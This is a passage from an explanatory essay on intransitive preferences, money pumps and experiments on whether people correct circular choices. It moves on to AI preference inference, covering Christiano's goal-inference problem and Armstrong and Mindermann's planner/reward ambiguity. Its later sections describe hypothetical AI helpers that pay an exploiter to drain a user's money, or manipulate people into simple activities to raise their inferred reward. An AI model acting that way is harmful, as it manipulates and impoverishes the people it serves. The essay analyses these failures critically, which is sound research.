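In Kader's two-trip example, the shopper seems to prefer basket 1 to basket 2 and also basket 2 to basket 1. This direct reversal conflicts with any fixed strict preference between the two baskets, whether or not the shopper's other preferences are transitive, so the example doesn't involve intransitivity. An intransitive cycle needs at least three baskets, and it is clear evidence against transitivity only if it doesn't contain a direct reversal.

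Recent studies have counted direct reversals and longer cycles separately, and they find that direct reversals account for nearly all the inconsistency. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget between three investments 50 times, at different prices. Only 20 people were perfectly consistent. The other 134 all made at least one direct reversal, and only 25 had a cycle that didn't contain one. Dembo and colleagues also calculated how much of the budget each person had in effect wasted through inconsistency. Counting longer cycles as well as direct reversals changed this figure for only four people.

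Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, found something similar in a year of barcode records from 1,664 Danish households. On average, transitivity affected the measured efficiency of a household's purchases in 7.7% of cases. They cite an earlier study with a figure of 2.39%. Households that reported more impulsive shopping violated transitivity somewhat more often, and those that worried more about money did so slightly less often.

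By this measure, the Danish households nevertheless appeared to waste almost half of their everyday budgets. To get that figure, Crawford and Pless assumed that each household had the same preferences all year, down to the individual product. They also had to fill in about 98% of the prices, because nobody records the price of a product that a household didn't buy that day. They drew the missing prices repeatedly from prices observed elsewhere in the data, and the 7.7% is an average over those draws.

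These results don't show that intransitive preferences hardly exist, because budget experiments leave them little room to appear. A cycle without a direct reversal can occur only if prices line up in a particular way, and it can't occur at all with only two goods. Youmbi finds that British household spending doesn't fit a model in which each person has their own transitive preferences, but does fit one that drops transitivity and still rules out direct reversals. A model with fewer requirements always fits at least as well. But unlike with the snacks, differences between people's transitive tastes weren't enough to explain the data.

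The studies show that most of the inconsistency in ordinary purchases isn't the kind the philosophical argument is about. The professor never prefers both A to B and B to A, and her preferences form a cycle only when the third contract is included.

### Why real money pumps are hard to find

Clear cases of someone making a living by pumping people are hard to find, though one might expect them if people can be pumped in a laboratory. People who have looked for such cases disagree about why they are hard to find.

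The simplest explanation is that few people have a cycle stable enough to exploit, as the evidence above suggests. A pump works only if the cycle stays the same while the exploiter trades through it. Someone like the adviser, whose ranking changes from day to day, might pay a small fee on Monday to move a meeting to the alumni centre and another on Wednesday to move it to the library. But each move would save her a walk, so she would get something for each fee.

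A second possibility is that people have cycles but don't act on them for long. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggests that people who see where their preferences are leading either change them or stop following them. This fits the experiment by Chu and Chu. Similarly, penny auctions, which charge a fee for every bid, whether or not it wins, appear to lose customers as people work out how much they are spending. Customers who don't work this out may run out of money.

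People may also refuse the trades because they are suspicious. A stranger who offers a series of oddly convenient trades probably knows something they don't, so refusing is sensible even for someone who can't see the trick. Suspicion would protect people with cyclic preferences from being pumped, but their preferences would still be cyclic.

Money pumps may be common but look like ordinary commerce. Some people take out a high-interest loan every month to get their pay two weeks early. If they cut back for a few months, they could save enough to stop borrowing and keep the same income without paying interest. Another example is a man who would buy a new games console, find he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console to a friend at a loss, and do the same a few months later.

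These losses are real, but they probably do not come from cyclic preferences. The borrower may never have a month with money to spare, and the man with the console wants different things in the shop than he does when the rent is due. Not every profitable round trip is a pump, either. A bookseller who buys a book in one shop and sells it for more in another profits from the difference in price, and neither shop needs to have cyclic preferences.

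If stable cycles are rare, most strangers offered a money pump should refuse to complete even one round. If people have cycles but learn quickly, many should pay once or twice and then stop. The laboratory results with bets and prices fit the second prediction, but that pump exploits a mismatch between two ways of asking what a bet is worth. Someone who could only offer swaps, as the dean does, would probably be able to pump far fewer people.

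## Whether people correct their intransitive choices when shown them

Even if few people have cycles stable enough to pump, an experimenter can show someone their own circular choices and ask whether they want to change any of them. If most people react as Savage did and give up at least one of the preferences, most cycles are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. Calling the cycles mistakes is much less convincing if people look at the whole cycle and keep it.

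In an early study from 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon talked with business executives for about half an hour each about principles of decision theory they might have violated. Most of their choices followed the principles either from the start or after the discussion. But an experimenter can easily steer such a discussion without meaning to. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) notes that several later papers raise this concern. Recent experiments therefore keep the experimenter out of the discussion, and their conclusions about transitivity conflict.

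### Adopting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, presented 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, with abstract rules for choosing between lotteries before showing them any lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to their choices or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their earnings. Under the transitivity rule, someone who chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so participants knew only that the prizes ranged from $0 to $30.

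Participants then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Finally, they saw every case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Most participants (83%) adopted the transitivity rule, but 43% of them then violated it at least once. Adopting a rule didn't seem to make people more likely to follow it. Across all six rules in the study, people broke the rules they had adopted 30% of the time and the rules they had turned down 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

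People might adopt a rule, or change their choices to fit it, just because an experimenter has put it in front of them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a reversed version of each rule. Under reversed transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C rather than A, which turns any orderly set of choices into a cycle. Only 11% adopted it. The participants resolved their conflicts as follows:

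| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both standing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

("Other" covers people who did both, and people who changed their choices but still broke the rule.)

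People changed their choices to fit transitivity in 27 of the 41 cases where their choices conflicted with it, and they dropped the rule and kept their choices in only two. Nobody rearranged their choices into a circle to fit reversed transitivity. This suggests that people weren't just obeying whatever rule they saw, although only about a dozen participants had adopted the reversed rule.

The pooled figures look worse for the rules, mainly because of dominance, which requires people to prefer a lottery that gives them a better chance of winning at least any given amount. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, and people left about half of those 194 unresolved. Some of them may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to review a rule and 65% at the last. Leaving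 a conflict unresolved is therefore weak evidence that someone is happy with it.

The results for transitivity also depend on the kind of intransitive choice people were correcting. One of the three tests used a price list, in which people typically make a series of choices between a gamble and a rising sum of money. Someone who takes $6 over the gamble but then takes the gamble over $7 has chosen in a circle, since they presumably prefer $7 to $6. Many participants who had switched back and forth like this corrected themselves. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that in the other two tests, one option was clearly better than the others in both average payout and risk of a bad result. Violations there were rare and probably came from inattention.

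Most of the 27 corrections therefore probably fixed slips that nobody would defend. We can learn little from them about someone like the coffee drinker, who has a reason for each of the three comparisons.

### A second look at the same data

Bayle and colleagues reran the original analysis and got the same numbers, but they objected to how it combined them. It treated every conflict as a separate piece of evidence, so someone with five conflicts counted five times, and rules with more test questions counted for more. They instead calculated a rate for each person and each rule:

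reconciliation rate = (violations before review − violations after) / violations before review

Someone who broke a rule twice and then changed their choices to repair one violation has a correction rate of 1/2. Bayle and colleagues compared the average correction rate for each rule with the average for its reversed version. The rate was significantly higher for the original rule in only two of the six cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

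This doesn't show that people reject the other four. One of them, consistency, requires a person to answer the same question the same way each time. People changed their choices to fit it in 79% of conflicts, but there were only seven conflicts with its reversed version for comparison. The comparison for transitivity is also imperfect, because the two rates come from partly different questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck left the price list out of the review of reversed transitivity because they couldn't explain what a completely intransitive list would look like.

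The contrast with the independence axiom, which Savage had violated in Allais's problem, is clearer. In an online follow-up with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its reversed version. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. One participant said the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched all of them to follow it. This participant seems to have used the rule to decide open questions more than to correct errors.

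Older work also suggests that people often stand by violations of independence. In a small 1974 experiment from *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, most people kept their answers to Allais's problems. In their second experiment, people read arguments for and against the independence axiom before choosing. Most then followed the axiom in Allais's problem, yet they rated the argument against it more convincing. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated this work in 2024 and 2025 with larger samples and real money, and their participants also often kept choices that violated the axiom. None of these studies tested transitivity.

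Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity explains the difference. Independence and dominance, as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, involve lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, and people may not see why their choices break such a rule even when shown that they do. Transitivity involves only three options and three comparisons. If this is right, people who keep choices that violate independence may have failed to understand the rule rather than rejected it. But consistency is arguably the simplest rule, and people violated it fairly often.

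Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people online. They tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives rather than transitivity, because so few people had adopted and violated the reversed version of transitivity that they would have had little to compare transitivity with. Under the independence rule, removing an option that someone didn't choose shouldn't change their choice among the rest. Suppose someone can have a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7, and picks the first. They should still pick it if the chance of $7 is removed. The $7 option is plainly worse than the $10 option, but its presence can make the $10 option look better.

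The average reconciliation rate was 21% for this rule and 7% for its reversed version. The difference is statistically significant, so the original pattern replicated, but most violations remained. In the original laboratory data, the rate for the same rule was about 71%. The online participants may not have paid much attention, since 78% adopted the rule and 51% adopted its reversed version, so at least 29% must have adopted both, although the two rules always lead to opposite choices.

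### Gambles that give people a reason

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the original experiment had made the rules look too good. It presented ordinary rules alongside absurd reversed ones, which made the ordinary rules seem obviously right. It also gave people no reason to break a rule and excluded anyone who had rejected the rule at the start.

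Their own experiment, at the University of Bonn, had no reversed rules, and it used gambles that could give people a reason to choose in a circle. One set of three looked like this, with the columns showing the chance of each event:

| | 32% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €20 | €6 | €6 | €0 |
| B | €15 | €15 | €2 | €0 |
| C | €10 | €10 | €10 | €0 |

Participants saw two of these gambles at a time. Someone who chooses A over B might get €6 when B would have paid €15. Someone who chooses B over C might get €2 instead of €10, and someone who chooses C over A might get €10 instead of €20. A person who mainly wants to avoid these large regrets will choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

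All 237 participants in the main analysis then reviewed their choices, whether or not they had adopted or broken a rule. They saw all their choices relevant to a rule together. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up not wanting the rule and still breaking it.

Transitivity was again fairly popular, with 68% adopting it at the start. Of all participants, 28% violated it. By this classification, 30 people violated it intentionally and 11 by mistake, so 73% of the clear cases were intentional. Another 26 violators fitted neither category, for example because they ended up wanting the rule but still breaking it. Intentional violators were therefore a little under half of all violators.

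The classification also makes it easier to count as an intentional violator than as a mistaken one. Herweg and colleagues count someone as intentional if they decline the transitivity rule, choose in a circle, and then click through the review without changing anything. To count as mistaken, a person has to change their choices. Tiredness can therefore add people to the intentional group but not to the mistaken group.

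Herweg and colleagues report that, across all the rules they tested, people changed their minds about the rule in 29% of intentional violations but only 3% of mistakes. So some intentional violators responded to the review by dropping a rule they had adopted. But in most intentional cases, the person had rejected the rule at the start and stuck with that decision.

People may turn down a rule they agree with. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it choose for them. Some people also like making their own decisions. Neither experiment let participants say that they found two lotteries equally good, so someone who didn't care which one they got could make intransitive choices and see nothing to correct.

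### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which participants are counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had first adopted a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues apply the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share for transitivity falls from 73% to a little under half, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. This greatly narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because in the original experiment, people who had adopted transitivity changed their choices to fit it 27 times and dropped the rule only twice.

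Regret about particular outcomes doesn't seem to explain the rest of the cycles. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same gambles in the plain format of the original experiment, which lists each gamble's prizes and chances separately, so participants couldn't see what the other gamble would have paid in the same event. Cycles should have become less common if such regret caused them, but 45% of these participants violated transitivity, compared with 28% in the main experiment. Of the clear cases, 83% were intentional.

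The gambles may matter more. In two of the original tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the rest, so anyone who chose in a circle had probably made a mistake and would be glad to fix it. The gambles in Bonn were harder to rank, since one had a higher top prize and another had a safer payout. Someone who chose in a circle there might have had a reason for each choice, or might have found all three gambles about equally good, and either way would have less to correct.

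In their review, Nielsen and Rehbeck told people that their choices were inconsistent with a rule and showed them one conflict at a time, whereas Herweg and colleagues only reminded people of what they had chosen and which choice followed the rule. Herweg and colleagues also called each rule a "choice assistant", partly because they worried that German students would feel obliged to follow anything called a rule. These differences could have reduced the pressure to conform in Bonn. The absence of reversed rules could have reduced it too, and may help explain why fewer people adopted transitivity there (68%, compared with 83% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment), even though both experiments used the same diagram to explain it.

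Because these changes came together, nobody can say how much each one contributed. A clearer test would use the Bonn gambles with both kinds of review and let people say they were indifferent.

### Asking for a ranking instead

Benjamin and colleagues tested transitivity without mentioning any rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Students compared five investment plans in pairs, in three formats. If a student's choices formed a cycle, the computer displayed a message saying it couldn't rank the plans and asking whether the student would like to rank them. Students could decline by ticking a box.

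Students who attended both sessions ranked the plans in 73% of 591 such cases. At the start, they had cycles in 38% of the places where one was possible, and by the end of the second session this had fallen to 5%. The change was much larger than for the other axioms in the study, where students made conflicting choices consistent 46% of the time.

However, the two kinds of review aren't equivalent, because a ranking can't contain a cycle, so any student who agreed to give one automatically became transitive. A student who still wanted a cycle after thinking about it could keep it only by ticking the box. Benjamin and colleagues did check whether people change their answers just because they are asked to reconsider, and students who reviewed choices that were already consistent changed them only 2% of the time. But this check covered the other axioms, not transitivity.

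Most of the students who refused to rank the plans didn't claim to have circular preferences. In 46% of these cases, they said that they didn't know which option they preferred, in 15% that the options were equally good, and in 14% that ranking was too hard. People who don't know what they prefer may have gaps in their preferences rather than cycles, although Benjamin and colleagues note that these students may not have tried very hard to decide.

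Before making any choices, the students had also read about a game-show winner, Ian Trantivi, who prefers the first of three piles of prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Of the students who later returned, 54% had said in the first session that they could imagine feeling this way about some choices. Their answers were almost unrelated to how often their own choices formed cycles, so being able to imagine a cycle doesn't seem to lead people into one. Most students still gave a ranking when asked.

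The corrections only partly lasted. Students who attended both sessions averaged 1.1 cycles out of a possible three at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end. By the start of the second session, the average had risen to 0.8, and it fell to 0.2 after another review. These students were willing to rank the plans, but many returned to intransitive choices when they compared the plans two at a time.

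Their revised choices weren't entirely stable either. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, the initial choices matched 73% of the time and the final ones 78% of the time. The review made their choices slightly more stable, but anyone using the corrected choices as a record of what a student really preferred would still have to decide which session's choices to use when the two differed.

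## What an observer infers if errors count as preferences

In a comment on an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, a reader imagined someone who has to say whether a distant digit of pi is even or odd. A gunman will shoot them in the foot if they are wrong, and they guess wrong. An observer who treats every choice as what the person wants has to conclude that they like being shot in the foot when someone asks them about mathematics. The reader added that the same person would refuse a plain offer to shoot their own foot off, so the observer can't explain the wrong answer as a general desire to lose a foot.

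If the gunman asks about many digits, the person will get about half of them right, so an observer who counts errors as preferences must infer that the person wants to be shot over some digits and not others. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to record what the person did. But an observer who wanted to help would keep asking about the digits the person had got wrong and shooting the person after each wrong answer, in the belief that the person preferred it.

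The problem matters most for people who design AI systems to learn users' preferences from their behavior. Christiano discusses one such plan, in which a system watches what a user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better according to them.

### Counting every trade as a gain

Suppose the professor would pay up to $50 for each swap the dean offers, and he charges her $20. An observer that trusts her choices records a gain of $30 per swap, or $90 each time she completes the circle of three swaps. After a hundred rounds, it has recorded a gain of $9,000, while she has lost $6,000 in fees.

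Suppose the observer has $600 to spend on her. It could give her the money and record a gain of $600, or it could pay the dean $10 for each extra offer, which would buy 60 more offers. She would accept them all, and the observer would record a gain of 60 × $30 = $1,800. It therefore pays the dean, and she loses another $1,200.

This observer has to attach value to the swaps themselves, much as the choice-fitted utility function did. Using that function only to describe the professor's behaviour cost her nothing, but she loses money once someone uses it to decide what to do for her.

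False beliefs cause the same trouble. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) describes someone who bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, this person turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The first bet pays $105 on average and the second $102.50. After three tails, the person makes the opposite error. When there are no earlier flips, they choose the better bet.

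The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Someone who cares only about the average payout would make the first choice if they believed that tails had a chance above 54%. But an observer could also infer that the person enjoys betting on tails after three heads, in which case they made no mistake.

The two explanations imply different kinds of help. Suppose we can offer this person either the same two bets on the coin that has just landed heads three times, or two slightly worse bets on a new coin, one paying $120 on heads and $89 on tails and the other paying $84 on heads and $120 on tails. They would choose the first bet on the new coin, worth $104.50 on average, but on the old coin they would again choose the bet worth $102.50. If we let them pick the coin, they may well pick the old one, because its bets pay slightly more and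 they think they can predict it. An observer who treats that choice as a preference will leave them $2 worse off on average.

### Predicting people and helping them

More data may not prevent such errors. Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use these to find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. He calls it easy because it leaves out the practical obstacles, but he thinks it remains wide open.

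An observer with the table can predict the person perfectly, and so imitate them. But in the pi example, an observer that imitated the person would give the same wrong answer. To do better, it has to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to throw out. A model of the person's mistakes supplies this information, which is why Christiano writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought". Machine learning normally judges a model by how well it predicts, but two error models that predict the same behaviour score equally well on that standard.

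Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might help, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question of what people want wasn't well defined.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stated the problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. These methods produce a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Most of them assume that people always choose the best action, or do so except for random slips.

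Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and describe a person by two unknowns. One is the reward function. The other is a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and limits. If π is the policy that the person actually follows, the two must satisfy

p(R) = π

For the person in the pi example, a reasonable pair would combine a reward function that assigns value to feet with a planner that can't calculate distant digits. As in Christiano's problem, the observer already knows the whole policy, so it can learn nothing more by watching. It only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

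The equation doesn't determine the planner or the reward function. Any reward function fits the person's behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a real person. Here they are for the professor, who accepts whatever swap the dean offers:

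| Planner | Reward for accepting | Reward for refusing | What a helper would have her do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Accept every offer |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Refuse every offer |
| Indifferent: accepts every offer, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Anything |

The first pair uses a reward function fitted to the professor's choices. The second reverses the sign of each reward, so she hates accepting offers and always does what she hates most. In the third, she wants nothing and accepts offers by reflex.

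The perverse pair happens to protect the professor's money, but it would be disastrous in other cases. A commenter on a post by Armstrong describes going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. An observer who assumed a perverse planner would take this as evidence that the commenter would rather have been stabbed.

A less obvious danger of treating a person as a perfect planner is that manipulating them can look helpful. If they can't make mistakes, nothing they are led to do can be bad for them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the sales that they like the product.

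They also argue that a helper might manipulate people even if it thought this view of them was very unlikely to be right. Suppose that someone's goals are hard to achieve, and the best life available to them scores 10 by their own reward function. A helper could instead manipulate them into some simple, repetitive activity. By their original reward function, the result scores 9.5. But if whatever they do after the manipulation counts as what they want, it scores 100. A helper that gives the second view a probability of only 1% expects a score of

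0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4,

which is more than 10, so it manipulates them.

### How badly a cautious helper can do

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a cautious helper can achieve little by looking for a course of action that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. They use a theorem about regret that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Regret here means the reward a helper could have obtained by knowing the right reward function, minus the reward it did obtain.

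Suppose a helper answers ten of the dean's offers on the professor's behalf. The professor gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, but the helper doesn't know whether she wants to accept them all or refuse them all. If it accepts all ten, its regret could be 10. If it accepts five and refuses five, its regret is 5 either way, and no plan has a better worst case. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, only one of which is rewarding. An agent that doesn't know which state is rewarding can do no better than alternate between them, and loses half of the attainable value.

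The general proof also pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of t steps. For every reward function R, there is another that gives 1 − R. A policy that earns a total of G under the first earns t − G under the second. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn under R. The regret of the policy is then

- M − G under R, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the opposite function.

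These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R. Choosing the R for which this is largest shows that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues studied a robot whose reward signal might be corrupted. They didn't find the result surprising, since they had allowed any connection between the signal and the real reward. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise allow any planner. The bound also covers only the worst case, so a helper with good reason to think some reward functions more likely than others can expect to do much better, though it can't get that reason from behaviour alone.

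Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows that a person chooses optimally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result. We can give each situation a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move without changing which policy is best. If future rewards count as much as present ones, these additions cancel over any round trip, so they can't make going in a circle worthwhile. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further restrictions, an observer also can't recover a person's patience, rewards and beliefs from their policy.

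Armstrong and Mindermann consider the ambiguity about planners worse. An observer who watches an optimal agent in enough different environments can learn what it wants, up to the choice of scale. If the agent's rationality is unknown, the observer may never learn this, because a planner that ignores rewards fits whatever the agent does in each new environment.

The same problem arises when the agent is an AI system. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that a language model may look selfish in a game with other players only because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. An observer who assumes that it plans perfectly will mistake its poor planning for a selfish preference.

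### Why simple explanations don't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This principle, Occam's razor, overcomes many results like the regret bound, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it fails here.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. The argument then goes as follows:

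1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A little extra code also turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the simplest possible.
3. A reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks, about which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. It is therefore probably more complex.

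Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Building a degenerate pair from it takes another 200 bits, while the reasonable pair needs another 50,000 for information about mistakes. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so the reasonable pair starts out 2^49,800 times less likely than the degenerate one. Both fit the behaviour perfectly, so no further observation can close the gap.

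Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, shows what kind of information a policy lacks. Someone hears a random number and then bids for milk chocolate, described by the seller as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour". Suppose they bid £3 for milk and £1 for dark, and a little more after a high number. They may prefer milk. They may instead prefer dark, valuing it at £3 and milk at £1, but have a bias that adds £2 for a pleasant word like "sweet" and subtracts £2 for an unpleasant one like "sour". Or they may prefer dark, but enjoy chocolate more or less depending on what people call it. Each explanation has two versions, because the random number's effect may be a bias or a real preference for bidding close to a number just heard. That makes six pairs of planner and reward function, all of which produce the same bids.

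Letting bidders choose the number themselves would not settle whether they enjoy naming prices near it or are biased by it. A bidder who enjoys naming nearby prices should choose a low number, so as to enjoy making a low bid. A bidder who knows about the bias and wants to avoid it might choose the price they would have bid anyway. But an observer can explain that choice as a preference too, by adding a reward for picking such numbers when asked. The extra reward seems contrived to us only because we already assume that people want money and don't care about random numbers.

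Occam's razor doesn't work with other measures of simplicity either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. The perfect planner has to run the policy once for each available action to find out which one earns the reward, but it can avoid this delay if it can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone also fails, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost trivial.

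### Weak points in the argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs a very long description. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take little code. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their main results "semi-formal".

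The third step is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of thought haven't produced a simple method for separating what people want from their mistakes. A referee for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) considered the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, but Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score. Another referee complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans.

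The conjecture could be false even if the reasonable pair is very complex, because human behaviour is very complex too. Perhaps people act by applying a flawed planner to a set of goals, and the shortest program for their behaviour works the same way. In the numerical example, the 50,000 bits about mistakes would then already be part of the million. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they have to include the whole program for the policy. The lack of a simple method is only weak evidence against this possibility, since nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either. That program might also have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, and then people could still disagree about which parts were goals.

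Few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics, even though a similar argument applies there. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they could choose a degenerate pair, such as a universe that starts out empty and a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. But physicists mainly want to predict events, and a bad division into laws and initial conditions does little harm if the predictions are right. A helper who already knows the whole policy has nothing left to predict, but needs the division itself to know what to help with.

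Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its opposite is almost as simple, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the two minus signs take 20 bits of code, the original is about a million times more likely than its opposite, but this advantage depends on the programming language. Engineers often write programs that minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, and in a language built around losses, the pair with the wrong signs could be shorter.

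Another limitation is that the results apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. Asking people what they want doesn't overcome this, because their answers are also behaviour, and the indifferent planner produces the words "I wanted to keep my foot" too.

Looking inside the agent can help an observer infer its preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only one possible hand could beat, but Bob is betting as if he has it. She calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are opposites in this situation, but her call fits both. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. An observer who could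 read the program would know whether she wanted to win or lose.

This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labels. Even knowing the whole mechanism may not tell us what an agent prefers. In Armstrong's post, a simple agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button. Pressing the switch again sends it back to the first. Although this describes the agent completely, we can say that it likes the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, as brain surgery might; that it likes the second button and the switch frees it from a constraint; or that the switch changes what it likes.

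### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner to decide which pairs of the two to take seriously. No observation can establish these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's claim that facts about what is the case can't by themselves establish what ought to be.

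In the pi example, one such assumption is that a maths question doesn't change whether someone wants to keep their foot. The wrong answer must then come from the planner. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly assume that money is worth the same to the bettor however a coin has landed, so the strange bets are evidence of a false belief.

Kőszegi and Rabin also show that economists need assumptions of this kind even if everyone is perfectly rational. Imagine someone whose well-being depends on the options they turn down. They are happiest if a painful early death is their only option, less happy if they eat cake when they could have died, and least happy if they die when they could have had cake. This person always chooses cake when both are available. If they specifically want death to be forced on them, they may also choose to have the cake available. No choice then reveals that they would be better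 off without it, so we can rule out such a preference only by common sense.

People make such assumptions about each other all the time. The mathematical results apply to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. But people don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A helper that takes its assumptions from people will therefore have to choose which people to take them from.

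It is unclear how many assumptions a helper needs. One commenter on Armstrong's post thinks a few obvious ones would be enough, since an example like the knife and the sandwich already rules out many harmful reward functions. Another suggests requiring the planner to score much better than chance on the reward function. Armstrong replies that excluding any particular reward function is easy, but a huge number of wrong ones would remain, and anyone who kept excluding them would end up writing out the right one by hand.

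Even a plausible assumption, such as that people are better than chance at getting what they want, can be false. Suppose that, for reasons nobody yet understands, people's actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A system that relied on this assumption might infer that people wanted that future.

Another comment on Armstrong's post proposes a more specific rule for trades that run in a circle. Suppose someone gives up A and a small token for B, then swaps B for C and C for A. They have A again but have lost the token. If they would also give up A for ten such tokens, the tokens must be worth something to them, so the commenter infers a bias, perhaps a habit of ignoring small costs or too much eagerness to trade. The commenter acknowledges that this assumes trading has no value in itself. A helper who made the same assumption would not pay the dean to make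 the professor more offers, but would still have to work out which of her three preferences to correct.

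## Inferring preferences with a separate account of error

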